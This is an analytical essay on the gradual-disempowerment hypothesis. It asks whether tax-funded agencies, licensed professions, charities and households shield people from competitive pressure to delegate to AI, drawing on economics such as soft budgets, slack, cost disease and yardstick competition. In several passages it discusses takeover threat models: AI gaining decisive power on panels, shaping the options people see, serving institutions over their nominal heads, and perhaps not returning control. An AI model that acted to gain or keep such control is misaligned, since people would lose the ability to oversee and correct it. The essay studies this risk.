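# Government, licensed professions, nonprofits and households as refuges from competitive pressure to delegate to AI

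## The claim that competition forces delegation to AI, and what shelter means

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems take over the work and decisions that used to give people that influence. It differs from the older picture of AI risk, in which one system or a coordinated group of systems quickly seizes control. On this account, the main driver is competition. An organisation that hands work to AI gets it done faster or more cheaply, and one that refuses loses customers and money until it closes. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the AI systems wanting power.

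A large part of society does not depend on winning customers, though. Tax offices and state schools run on public money, solicitors and doctors hold licences that bar others from doing their work, charities rely partly on gifts, and families sell nothing. Anyone who finds the hypothesis too gloomy can object that these sheltered sectors have no obvious competitor to drive them out of business.

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, so that people no longer do it or no longer check it closely. An organisation faces competitive pressure to delegate when it may otherwise lose customers or funds to an organisation that delegates, or be driven out of existence by it.

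### The argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the hypothesis its name. It begins by explaining why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. A state needs clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs staff, so neither can go too far beyond what those people will tolerate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

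As AI systems become cheaper or better than people at one function after another, managers and officials come under pressure to remove people from the process. A firm that keeps strict human oversight has to pay the overseers and wait for them, so it falls behind firms that do neither. "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not", the authors write. Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the money on shaping law and public opinion to favour more replacement.

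The argument depends mostly on the sentence about displacement, which describes a process of selection. Suppose one insurer has an adjuster read every claim, while another lets an AI system settle claims and has a person look at one in a hundred. If customers cannot tell the difference and the second insurer charges ten per cent less, customers will switch, and the first insurer will copy it or close. The argument is strong for markets because it holds even if nobody at the first insurer thinks delegation is a good idea. But it requires that organizations reluctant to delegate can go out of business.

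Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* drops that condition. It argues that every corporation, person and government must put AI in charge and take humans out of the loop, or lose to others who will. The economist Tyler Cowen had doubted this, partly because he saw no reason to expect AI systems in different countries to collude against people. Mowshowitz answers that nobody needs to collude, since owners will voluntarily free their systems from close control once it worsens their results. That works as a reply to Cowen, but losing means bankruptcy for a corporation and less money for a person, while a government that is less efficient than its neighbour usually goes on governing and issuing passports.

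Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that feedback in scenarios of this type only reinforces the risk and nothing counteracts it. Among the missing mechanisms he lists diffusion at different speeds. He also borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. An insurer that refuses goes out of business, whereas a tax office could keep relying on clerks for decades. Jedlička looks for resistance mainly in social conflict and mobilisation, but a budget that funds clerks whatever they cost would also slow delegation, with much less conflict.

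### What pushes a state that has no competitors

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have three motives to delegate to AI that do not depend on markets: rivalry with other states, administrative efficiency and tighter control over the population.

Rivalry between states is the closest parallel to the insurers' situation, because a state can lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how, in an arms race, failing to adopt a superior system may come to look irresponsible. This applies to armies and intelligence services, but much less to the question of who should decide a disability claim. The argument can be stretched to cover the benefits office, since a state with cheaper administration has more left to spend on its army, but that pressure is weak and slow.

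Pressure for efficiency differs from competition because an agency that resists it doesn't get closed. A minister sees that an AI system handles cases at a fraction of the cost and wants the savings or the shorter queue. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck "rationally optimize it away". That conclusion seems hasty, because the head of an agency may lose staff, budget and standing along with the bottleneck, and whether he goes ahead depends on which of these he cares about.

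Rulers have a further reason to adopt AI, which is control. AI gives a state better ways to watch and influence its citizens, and the state presumably needs fewer officials who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect all this to leave politicians deciding in name only, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and explain existing law to them.

Of the reasons in this list, only rivalry compels anyone to delegate. People in government may want efficiency and control, but they can want something and not act on it, so these motives support a weaker claim than "displaced". However, an official who wants to delegate can do so without pressure from a competitor, and tax funding will not stop him.

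### How strong is the pressure?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he labels very rough, Tom Davidson asks how strong the selection pressure to "compete viciously" is compared with people's self-interested reasons not to lose control completely. He counts aligned AI systems (ones that pursue what their users intend), the formal powers of office, and human wealth as factors that favor human control. He also thinks coordination may be easier than pessimists assume, because governments can regulate companies and only a few companies and states lead in AI. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

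He also doubts that handing over decisions is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI system could be the worse mistake.

Kulveit's reply to the post describes offices that keep their titles but lose their power. HMRC, the British tax authority, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had considerable say in what they collected and could spend the proceeds, but today HMRC collects taxes in his name without his involvement. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than whoever nominally runs it. A commenter on the same post objected that kings did not lose their power by drift, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The commenter is right about the history, but Kulveit's point about institutions still holds, because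 a tax office could keep doing its job faithfully while its director understands less and less of what it does.

Another co-author of the paper replied to Davidson that well-informed leaders may still accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power for themselves, after which the AI takes over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest to do the same.

Davidson has presidents and the heads of AI companies in mind, but his question applies with more force to lower-level managers. The manager of a county planning department has almost no competitors, and she has ordinary reasons to keep her staff and her influence over decisions. If the wish to keep control ever outweighs the pressure to compete, it should do so in a job like hers. But she may not want to keep control of every planning file.

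### Three tests of shelter

So the word "sheltered" hides several things, and an organisation that no rival can close might still delegate on the first afternoon. Three questions pull them apart:

- **Closure:** can a cheaper rival close the organisation?
- **Rule:** does a rule forbid or limit the delegation?
- **Gain:** does anyone inside gain from delegating?

Suppose that the AI system can do the work at all. Then, roughly:

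delegation happens if (no rule stops it) and (closure threatens, or someone inside gains)

This is crude, since gains vary in size and some people inside lose. But it shows that public money, or not having to sell anything, removes the threat of closure without changing the gain from delegating. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on the threat of closure in its argument about firms, and mostly on the gain in its argument about the state.

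A tax office is safe from closure because taxpayers cannot take their returns elsewhere. Tax law may require an officer to make certain determinations, but this gives limited protection against delegation to AI, because the government that wants the savings also drafts the amendments. Delegation saves the finance ministry money and lets managers clear their backlogs, but staff who lose their jobs gain nothing.

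The solicitor's firm has very little shelter, though it is the case people are most likely to misjudge. A licence shelters the profession by keeping non-lawyers out of reserved work, but it doesn't protect a firm from other solicitors. A firm across the street that drafts its contracts with AI and charges half as much can put this one out of business. Licensing rules determine who may sign a document or speak in court, but they tend not to specify how the document is drafted. The partners also keep whatever they save, so they gain directly from delegating. On these tests, the firm looks more like the insurer than the tax office.

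A charity hospital is partly sheltered from competition. *Choice and Competition in Public Service Provision* (Besley and Malcomson, 2016) models the entry of an alternative provider into services such as health care, where the incumbent is a not-for-profit organisation. Entry depends on cost efficiency and on the incumbent's preferences, in particular how paternalistic it is. A cheaper rival can therefore enter, though gifts and an endowment may let the hospital run at a higher cost for years. Medical licensing limits what the hospital can delegate to AI. No shareholders profit from the savings, but doctors who type up notes in the evening have a great deal to gain from delegating, as does a board that wants to treat more patients with the same money.

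Households are the best protected of the four from closure, since no rival can shut down a family, but almost no rules limit what they delegate to AI. Parents can use a chatbot to plan meals or answer a child's question without asking for approval, and whoever delegates benefits immediately. The main limit is that people often want to do the task themselves. Most parents, for example, aren't trying to spend less time reading to their children.

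### Use and delegation, refuge and delay

A nurse who has an AI system draft a discharge letter, then reads it and corrects the dose, has used a tool. She has delegated the task if she sends the letter unread. Both cases involve the same software and the same licence fee, so counting AI users doesn't show how many of them delegate.

Requiring a manager's signature does not guarantee that the manager makes the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. Mowshowitz adds that overseers may stop trying if they know that they decide worse than the machine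 and slow it down, because they expect the organisation to replace them if they argue. Secure jobs in a tax office should reduce that fear, but not boredom, which could also make overseers stop trying.

Even so, handing work to an AI is not always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations with AI models, does not count deference to an AI as disempowerment by itself. Its criteria include whether the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really their own. The same paper predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. If so, hospitals and law firms will first face pressure to use AI, and may gradually come to delegate to it as they check its work less.

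The other distinction is between a refuge, a sheltered sector in which people keep a lasting share of the decisions, and a delay, in which the sector only delegates later than the market does. Kulveit and colleagues list required human oversight of key decisions among their proposals for slowing or averting disempowerment, but they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. A tax-funded agency offers only a delay if it is protected only by voters' willingness to pay for human staff and those staff keep getting more expensive relative to AI.

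The right to decide is also of little use without the ability to do so. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which people choose between maintaining a capability of their own and relying on AI. In that model, natural selection can preserve some independence, but it may preserve less than control over AI requires, for instance when failures caused by depending on AI are rare enough. The model concerns natural selection among humans, so it applies to offices only by analogy. But an agency whose AI system fails once in ten years likewise has little reason to keep staff who could do the work without it.

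The disempowerment argument depends heavily on whether the sheltered sectors are refuges or only lag behind. If they are refuges, the step from "firms must delegate" to "society delegates" fails. That failure would damage Kulveit and colleagues' argument most in the case of the state. They expect that as people lose influence over the economy, they will rely more on the state to tax, redistribute and enforce property rights, so a state that still ran on human decisions would be supporting the rest of society. If the sectors only lag, the conclusion still holds, but society delegates later.

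Shelter that only delays delegation still has some value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and it counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A court or tax office that still employs people who know the work is one such means for as long as it lasts. Davidson thinks a gradual risk will be easier to understand and respond to once it has begun to appear. But Mowshowitz finds plausible an estimate by the researcher known as Davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away. If that is right, a court system that delegates ten years after the banks would still have human judges when control was lost, and the value of the delay would depend on whether anyone outside the courtroom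 still had to obey them.

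## Theory: why organisations that cannot be driven out of business might still delegate

### Selection, and what it needs

The claim that firms must delegate or close applies an older idea from economics. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that markets can produce sensible-looking behaviour even when the people running firms cannot know which choice will bring the most profit. Firms try different things, those that lose money close, and the survivors appear to have used good judgement. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think they had chosen it wisely.

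Another of his examples applies almost directly to AI. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce in response. All of them may be telling the truth, but firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, if every insurer promised today to keep its human adjusters, we would still know little about whether humans will be settling claims in ten years.

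The argument depends on someone trying delegation, as well as on the possibility of failure. Alchian distinguishes the probability that a type of behaviour appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared. He also stresses that firms only have to beat their actual rivals, just as the prize in a race goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". If every firm in an industry keeps its adjusters, there is no pressure to replace them until one firm does.

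Suppose ten of a hundred insurers delegate to AI, a fifth of the others close each year, and none changes its policy. After ten years, about ten of the other ninety remain, so half the surviving insurers delegate. Now suppose ten of a hundred benefits offices delegate, but none can close. If none changes its policy either, ten still delegate after ten years, because selection can't change the share unless some offices close.

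All ninety offices might still delegate next spring because their directors like the idea. Motives matter a great deal when losses can't put an office out of business. To predict what the offices will do, we need to know what the people inside them want and what stops them from getting it.

Suppose one of these offices employs two hundred caseworkers to decide disability claims. A vendor offers an AI caseworker that reads the form and the medical evidence and decides the claim, at a tenth of the cost per case. Claimants cannot go elsewhere, and we assume the law permits the purchase.

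### Reasons to refuse, or to take years

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied organisations that overspend and survive. An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects a funder to cover its losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) argues that a single bailout does not create the problem, which develops only once people have come to count on rescue. The degree of softness depends on how probable the manager thinks a rescue is.

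Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, followed 42 Hungarian hospitals that were in financial trouble in mid-2002. That year, 36 of them received a bailout. None closed before 2007, when the authorities became much stricter and five either shut or merged with another organisation. Of the 38 hospitals in a large rescue programme in 1996, 16 were rescued again in the next programme in 2002.

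An earlier article also called *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai 1986) argued that softening the budget constraint makes organisations respond less to prices. An AI caseworker at a tenth of the cost of a human one is a very large change in price, but the director of the benefits office can ignore it if she expects the ministry to cover her overspending. The theory therefore predicts that the office will be slow to replace its staff.

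A soft budget doesn't imply that the office will be slow to buy AI, though. Doctors in Kornai's account want the latest equipment because they want to help patients and keep up with their profession. Patients want it too, and a soft budget lets the hospital pay for it. A benefits office in the same position might buy the AI caseworker early and keep all two hundred staff. Whether this counts as delegation depends on what work the staff then do.

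The protection also depends on a funder that will not refuse a rescue. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this with other problems of commitment over time. A ministry can announce that it will never again rescue a hospital, but when the hospital runs out of money, patients protest and paying looks better than closing it. Tax funding alone does not produce this effect. A benefits office that gets a fixed sum each year, with no hope of more, has a hard budget even though it has no rivals. Kornai describes patients, doctors, hospitals and local governments each pushing the cost of overspending up to the next level, until it reaches the central government. The central government also has the most reason to stop paying, and in Hungary it eventually did.

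Another reason for delay is that change is a nuisance. John Hicks remarked in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life, meaning that a firm without rivals may take part of its advantage as ease rather than money. Harvey Leibenstein generalised the point in 1966, arguing that people have some freedom over how hard and carefully they work, so an organisation under little outside pressure tends to run at a higher cost than necessary. He called this gap X-inefficiency, though it is more commonly called slack. The theory applies only where pressure is weak and improvement takes effort from someone who gains little from it.

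The director of the benefits office fits this description well. To install the AI caseworker, she has to run a tender, negotiate with the union and operate two systems side by side for a year, and she may have to explain a scandal to a parliamentary committee. If she expects to move to another job in three years, she may well decide to wait, because her successor would get the benefit of an easier office.

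The same liking for an easy life encourages a caseworker with forty files on her desk to use the chatbot already on her computer, because trying it takes a few minutes and saves her an hour that afternoon. Slack therefore predicts that employers will be slow to deploy AI systems, but that workers will be quick to pick up tools on their own initiative. It also predicts that once the AI caseworker is running, the easiest thing will be to approve whatever it decides. Slack protects whatever routine an office already has, so it favours human decisions only while people still make them.

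In Henry Hansmann's 1980 account, a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it. He thought such organisations arise where customers or donors can't easily judge what they are paying for. For example, someone who pays for meals in a distant country can't check that anyone ate them. An owner who could keep the savings would be tempted to send fewer meals, so donors prefer an organisation whose managers can't keep the surplus.

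If a charity ran the benefits office under contract, its director could not pocket what the AI caseworker saved, so she would lack the law partners' motive to delegate. This restraint matters most where quality is hard to see, which is also where careless delegation is easiest to hide. But it works only if the charity doesn't pass the savings to her as bonuses and she has no other use for the money. Directors often do have another use for it. One with a long waiting list, like the hospital board that wants to treat more patients, may delegate sooner than a lazier colleague would. Civil servants cannot keep the savings either, and if the treasury takes back whatever the office doesn't spend, they have even less to gain than the charity's director.

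### Reasons to delegate when nobody is competing

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three pressures make organisations in the same field more alike. A funder, or another body that an organisation depends on, can force a practice on it. Managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that seem successful. And professionals who trained in the same places carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. A practice can spread in these ways even if it works no better than the one it replaces. Adopting it makes an organisation look properly run, which helps it keep the trust of funders and the public.

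A benefits office might adopt an AI caseworker because the ministry tells every agency to produce an AI plan by March, because the director reads about a neighbouring office that cleared its backlog with one, or because the director hires a head of technology who installed the same product in her last job.

Alchian had already noticed how much firms copy one another. He lists six causes, including the lack of a clear criterion for decisions, general uncertainty, and the impossibility of finding the best course by trial and error. Only one of the six, the knowledge that a firm must do better than its competitors, requires a market. The other five apply at least as well to a benefits office, which, unlike a firm, has no yearly profit figure and may never find out how many claims it wrongly refused. Alchian adds that copying spares people from having to make a real decision, since a novel choice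 that goes wrong becomes "inexcusable". A director who buys what neighbouring offices bought can cite their choice if the purchase fails.

Firms that copy a bad practice lose money, and some close, but benefits offices can go on copying one for decades. Delegation could therefore spread among them even if it saved nothing. Refusal could spread the same way. If the most admired office keeps its caseworkers and wins prizes for it, other directors will want to do the same. DiMaggio and Powell give good reasons to expect the offices to become alike, but not to expect them all to delegate.

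Copying also explains offices' announcements better than their practices. A director who mainly wants to look modern can buy an AI system, hold a public launch and leave the caseworkers to decide claims as before.

Besides a good reputation or a shorter working day, some people in government want control, including over their own officials. Writers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and get around human checks. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on public administration theory to warn that highly capable AI could push societies towards a despotic state, through surveillance and control, or towards one that loses its legitimacy to private actors with better AI.

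The wish for control could lead an organisation to delegate to AI even where doing so saves no money. In the benefits office, two hundred caseworkers each read "unable to work" a little differently. A minister who wants a stricter reading has to issue guidance, pay for training and hope that people follow it. With the AI caseworker, she can change one instruction one evening and have it apply to every claim the next morning. She might pay for that even if the system cost more than the staff, but only if she can approve the purchase and the system follows her instructions. Caseworkers who like using their own judgement will object, as will those who expect to lose their jobs. The director may side with them, since much of her influence comes from the same discretion.

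### Who decides: the RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, model how decisions move from people to AI in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. In that theory, a coalition is decisive over a choice if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

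Imagine that three officers at the benefits office decide appeals by majority vote. Any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition:

{Ann, Ben}, {Ann, Carol}, {Ben, Carol}

The office replaces Carol with an AI system. Ann and Ben can still outvote it if they agree. Then the office replaces Ben with another system. Now the two systems can outvote Ann on any appeal if they agree. A staffing plan would show each step as one officer replaced by one system, but people lost the power to decide appeals on their own only at the second step.

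This example combines two of the three pathways that Moon and Boudreaux describe: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in a decision, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Each can also occur without the other. The office could cut the panel to Ann alone, or it could keep all three officers and give votes to three AI systems.

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three. Ann, Ben and Carol might keep their votes while an AI system prepares each file and lists the possible outcomes. If the list never includes "pay for six months, then review", they are unlikely to choose it.

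The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Taken literally, this describes an extreme concentration of power, and a small group of human rulers could satisfy it. Boudreaux has AI in mind, and he gives three reasons why people might not get control back. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing systems from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. For example, an office that let its last caseworker go eight years ago might have nobody who can still do the work.

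*Policy myopia* describes a similar loss of human capacity. In its simulation, institutions reach the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. The model is speculative and was not fitted to any real agency's record, so the figures are very weak evidence of how long the benefits office has before it reaches that point.

Competition does not appear in Moon and Boudreaux's summary of the RAND model, either among the pathways or among the measures. All three pathways could operate in an office with no rivals. But the pathways only cover how decisions pass to AI, and they don't include a reason for an office to let that happen. The model is therefore more useful for detecting delegation in an office sheltered from competition than for predicting it.

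It also suggests how to write a floor, a rule that keeps a minimum share of decisions with people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum human participation in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high. The benefits office could require at least two of the three panel members to be human. That would have prevented Ben's replacement, but it would not change who writes the list of options.

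### Telling the explanations apart

If all hundred benefits offices used AI caseworkers in 2036, nearly every theory here could claim the result. The path by which they got there would say more:

| Explanation | What should bring delegation on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Offices that refuse lose their work or close | The same offices change their minds and none closes |
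| Soft budget constraint | The funder stops covering overspending | Offices cut staff while rescue still looks certain |
| Quiet life and slack | Delegating becomes less trouble than carrying on | Directors push through hard projects without outside pressure |
| Limits on taking profits | Managers find a way to benefit from savings | Nonprofits replace staff as fast as similar firms do |
| Copying | A funder demands it or a respected office does it | Offices ignore their peers and follow only their own costs |
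| Control | Leaders and staff disagree about how to decide cases | Leaders show no interest in who sets the system's instructions |

Selection is the easiest to check. Somebody only has to find out whether the offices that refused have gone or have converted.

A budget cut would not distinguish Kornai's explanation from the quiet-life explanation, because both predict that offices under pressure will delegate to AI. A better test would have the ministry pay for installing the AI system and handle the union talks, but leave the office's budget unchanged. A director who had refused only to avoid trouble should then accept the system, while one who had ignored costs because she expected a rescue would have no more reason to cut staff than before.

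Copying is harder to establish, because an improved product may also lead offices to buy in the same year. A researcher would want to compare offices that face the same prices and have similar backlogs but differ in whether their directors are in close contact with an early adopter. If the well-connected offices buy first, that points to copying, although they may also have learned from the early adopter that the system works. A failed pilot at a neighbouring office would help distinguish the two, because an office that learns should then hesitate, while one that mostly wants to resemble its peers may go ahead if they do.

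All of these tests need a measure of delegation, and buying an AI system doesn't show how much an organisation delegates to it. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision it handles. Override rates are ambiguous by themselves. If caseworkers overturn eight per cent of the system's decisions in its first year and one per cent in its third, the system may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the files. The time they have for each decision helps to distinguish the two, since forty seconds isn't enough to read a medical file. The office could also slip in a few files with known mistakes each month and count how many the caseworkers correct.

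## Theory: how pressure passes from competitive to sheltered sectors

Leakage is the spread of competitive pressure from market sectors to sheltered ones through the links between them. No rival can put a government benefits office out of business, for example, but its caseworkers can leave for better pay, its budget comes from taxes on other people's income, and its ministry can find out what a private insurer spends on settling a claim.

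### Cost disease

Suppose insurers give their adjusters AI tools that let each one settle twice as many claims. Adjusters are now worth more, so insurers bid up their pay. Caseworkers at a benefits office could do the adjusters' job, so the office has to pay them more or lose them. The caseworkers still decide six claims a day, as they did ten years ago, so if the office raises their pay, each claim costs more to decide.

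Labour-intensive services become relatively more expensive when productivity and wages grow elsewhere, an effect economists call cost disease. William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s, expected city budgets to keep rising because schools and hospitals had little scope to raise output per worker.

Say that sheltered services take 25% of a country's spending. Their cost then doubles relative to everything else, while people go on using services and other goods in the same proportion. For every 75 spent on other goods, services now take 50 instead of 25:

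50 / (50 + 75) = 0.5 / 1.25 = 40%

Taxes, fees or donations have to cover the extra fifteen points. If they don't, people must accept less service than they want, or the service must run with fewer staff, most obviously by using AI.

The country can still afford the 40%. Suppose the cost of the services doubled because market workers now produce twice as much. If the services employ 40 of every 100 workers instead of 25, and the market employs 60 instead of 75, people get 60% more of both. Coey (2025), arguing against using cost disease to play down AI, makes the related point that spending shifts towards slow-growing sectors because the output of fast-growing ones has become so abundant and cheap.

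The government could also refuse to raise the share. It would then keep 25 workers in the services, and they would do as much as before while market output doubled. Cost disease alone therefore doesn't force the benefits office to dismiss anyone. The pressure comes from people who have twice as many goods and would also like a shorter queue at the office.

### What AI does to the public budget

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, quantify this for the European Union. Their model has a market sector and a tax-funded sector that covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work. They estimate from capital's share of each sector's income that machines and software already do about 54% of tasks in the market sector and 22% in the tax-funded sector. In their main scenario, AI raises these shares by 5 and 2.5 percentage points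 respectively, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less.

Wages then rise by 2.8%, and public services become 1.5% more expensive relative to market goods. If governments let services grow in line with demand, the deficit widens by 0.87% of the economy's value added, even though output grows by 12%. Cost disease accounts for only about a tenth of the wider deficit. The rest arises because automation shifts income from labour to capital, and EU governments take about 37% of labour income but only 20% of capital income.

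These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they suggest that the benefits office may come under pressure mainly because the people who used to pay for it earn a smaller share of the country's income, and only slightly because its caseworkers have become expensive. The pressure is also fairly mild. Public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, while people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

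Bastani and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Andersen and Kreiner on whether tax-funded services can survive cost disease. The paper shows that changes to income tax could preserve the services without leaving any household worse off. However, average tax rates would have to rise at every level of income, which few governments would want to campaign on.

In Bastani and colleagues' model, automating public services slightly worsens the deficit. It widens by 0.83 points if AI adds nothing to automation in public services and by 0.92 points if AI adds as much there as in the market. Public automation makes the country richer, so people want more public services, but all the extra income goes to capital, which is lightly taxed.

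A minister would probably automate anyway, because the savings on caseworkers appear in her own department's budget, while the effect on tax receipts is the treasury's problem and hard to trace to her decision. And if the government has decided to hold services at their present level, public automation does reduce the deficit further. In the model, the deficit then shrinks by 1.29 points without any public automation and by 1.78 points if public services automate as fast as the market. This suggests that a government set on restraint has more reason to push offices towards AI than one that lets services grow with demand.

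The deficit depends even more on who owns the machines. If foreign investors finance all the added capital and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit widens by 2.9 points, whether or not services grow. European governments that buy AI from American companies may have reason to worry about this. Governments could offset the main scenario's 0.87 points by letting pensions and other cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, but recipients would bear the cost.

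### If AI holds wages down

Cost disease pushes sheltered sectors to delegate to AI only if wages rise. If AI makes adjusters redundant faster than it makes the remaining ones more valuable, the redundant adjusters will apply for jobs at the benefits office, which can then hire caseworkers for less. Human-run services become cheaper to keep, which weakens the cost pressure to delegate.

Bastani and colleagues get this result when they hold the amount of capital fixed, so that firms compete for the same machines. Wages fall by 9 to 10%. Public services become cheaper, but the deficit widens by 0.47 points because the tax base still shifts towards capital. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reports a similar result from a different model. With AI capacity fixed, a step of automation raises output by about 5% and lowers wages by about 11%.

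In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) use historical data from the United States and eleven other industrial countries to estimate how automation affects wages when it lowers labour's share of income. They estimate that the average wage would rise in all twelve countries, because output grows enough to outweigh workers' smaller share. They attribute about 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. The American estimate is more reliable because it uses 66 years of data, compared with about 26 for the others. The results assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

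Recent American figures look less encouraging. Fortune (2026) reported that labour's share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and the economist Gregory Daco described real compensation as flat or slightly down. But these figures cover a single quarter in which oil prices raised inflation, and the article attributes the productivity growth mostly to older automation, cost discipline and capital spending. The figures are therefore very weak evidence of how AI will affect wages.

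*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a reason to expect human work to remain valuable for decades. It models production as a chain of tasks that must all be done, so the slowest-improving tasks limit total output. People still do those tasks, and their wages can rise as machines get better at the others. If AI follows the pattern of past automation, growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The draft is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to judge which tasks had been automated in which year, a step they call heroic.

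Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI systems can do all valuable work if given enough computing power. No employer would then pay a person more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. Average wages would stay above today's level but stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. A human judge might earn the same salary in an economy ten times larger, so the courts would take a shrinking share of spending, rather than the growing share expected under cost disease.

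Restrepo lists judicial work as an example of work that might stay human, because the economy can grow without more of it. AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, perhaps alongside people, and his examples of this work include decision making, policing and national security. He offers both sets of examples only as illustrations. In his model, people keep judicial work only where they are cheaper than the computing power that would replace them, and no licence or tax funding protects them.

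Wages therefore seem most likely to stagnate or fall while chips and data centres are scarce, then rise again once firms can build more, for as long as some necessary work still needs people. Bastani and colleagues also interpret their fixed-capital case as the short run, though they don't model the transition. Cost disease ends if AI can eventually do everything.

But lower wages may not reduce the temptation to delegate by much. If the AI caseworker costs a tenth as much as a human one and wages fall by 10%, it then costs a ninth as much, so a director who wanted it before will still want it. Lower wages matter more where the saving is already small. In Bastani and colleagues' fixed-capital case, machines become more expensive as wages fall, and the saving from automating a task shrinks from 20% to 3 or 4%, which few directors would think worth a tender and a dispute with the union.

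### Rivalry without a market

A funder can also make offices compete with each other. Under ordinary regulation, a monopoly that recovers its own costs has little reason to cut them, since any saving lowers the price it may charge. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. A firm then keeps what it saves by cutting costs and loses money if it fails to cut them. Shleifer showed that each firm would choose the efficient amount of cost reduction, and that the scheme can be adapted to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe.

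Suppose the ministry funds five benefits offices, each of which spends £100 on a claim. It announces that from now on it will pay each office the average cost of the other four. One office installs the AI caseworker and gets its cost down to £60. The ministry still pays that office £100, leaving a surplus of £40 per claim. Each of the others now gets

(60 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = £90

and is £10 short on every claim. After a second office delegates, the remaining three are £20 short. The last office to keep its caseworkers is £40 short. When it gives in, the ministry pays all five £60 and nobody has a surplus.

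The directors have faced nearly the same choice as the insurers, even though no claimant has changed offices and no office has closed. Each office that delegates also increases the pressure on those that refuse. Yardstick competition therefore passes more pressure to sheltered sectors than cost disease does, because cost disease affects all five offices at once and gives none of them a reason to delegate first.

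Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, already paid hospitals in a very similar way. It sets a payment for each group of diagnoses, so a hospital that treats a hip fracture for less keeps the difference. A charity hospital has no shareholders, but it receives the same payment as a commercial one. If commercial hospitals lower the average cost of treatment by having AI systems write up notes and plan discharges, payments based on that average will eventually fall for the charity hospital too.

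The scheme can fail in several ways. If the ministry always covers the shortfall, the budget constraint is soft and the yardstick has no effect. An office can argue that its claimants are sicker than average, and the ministry may be unable to check. All five directors could also agree to keep their caseworkers, which would leave the average at £100. Five directors who meet every month might well reach such an agreement, but a few hundred hospitals could not.

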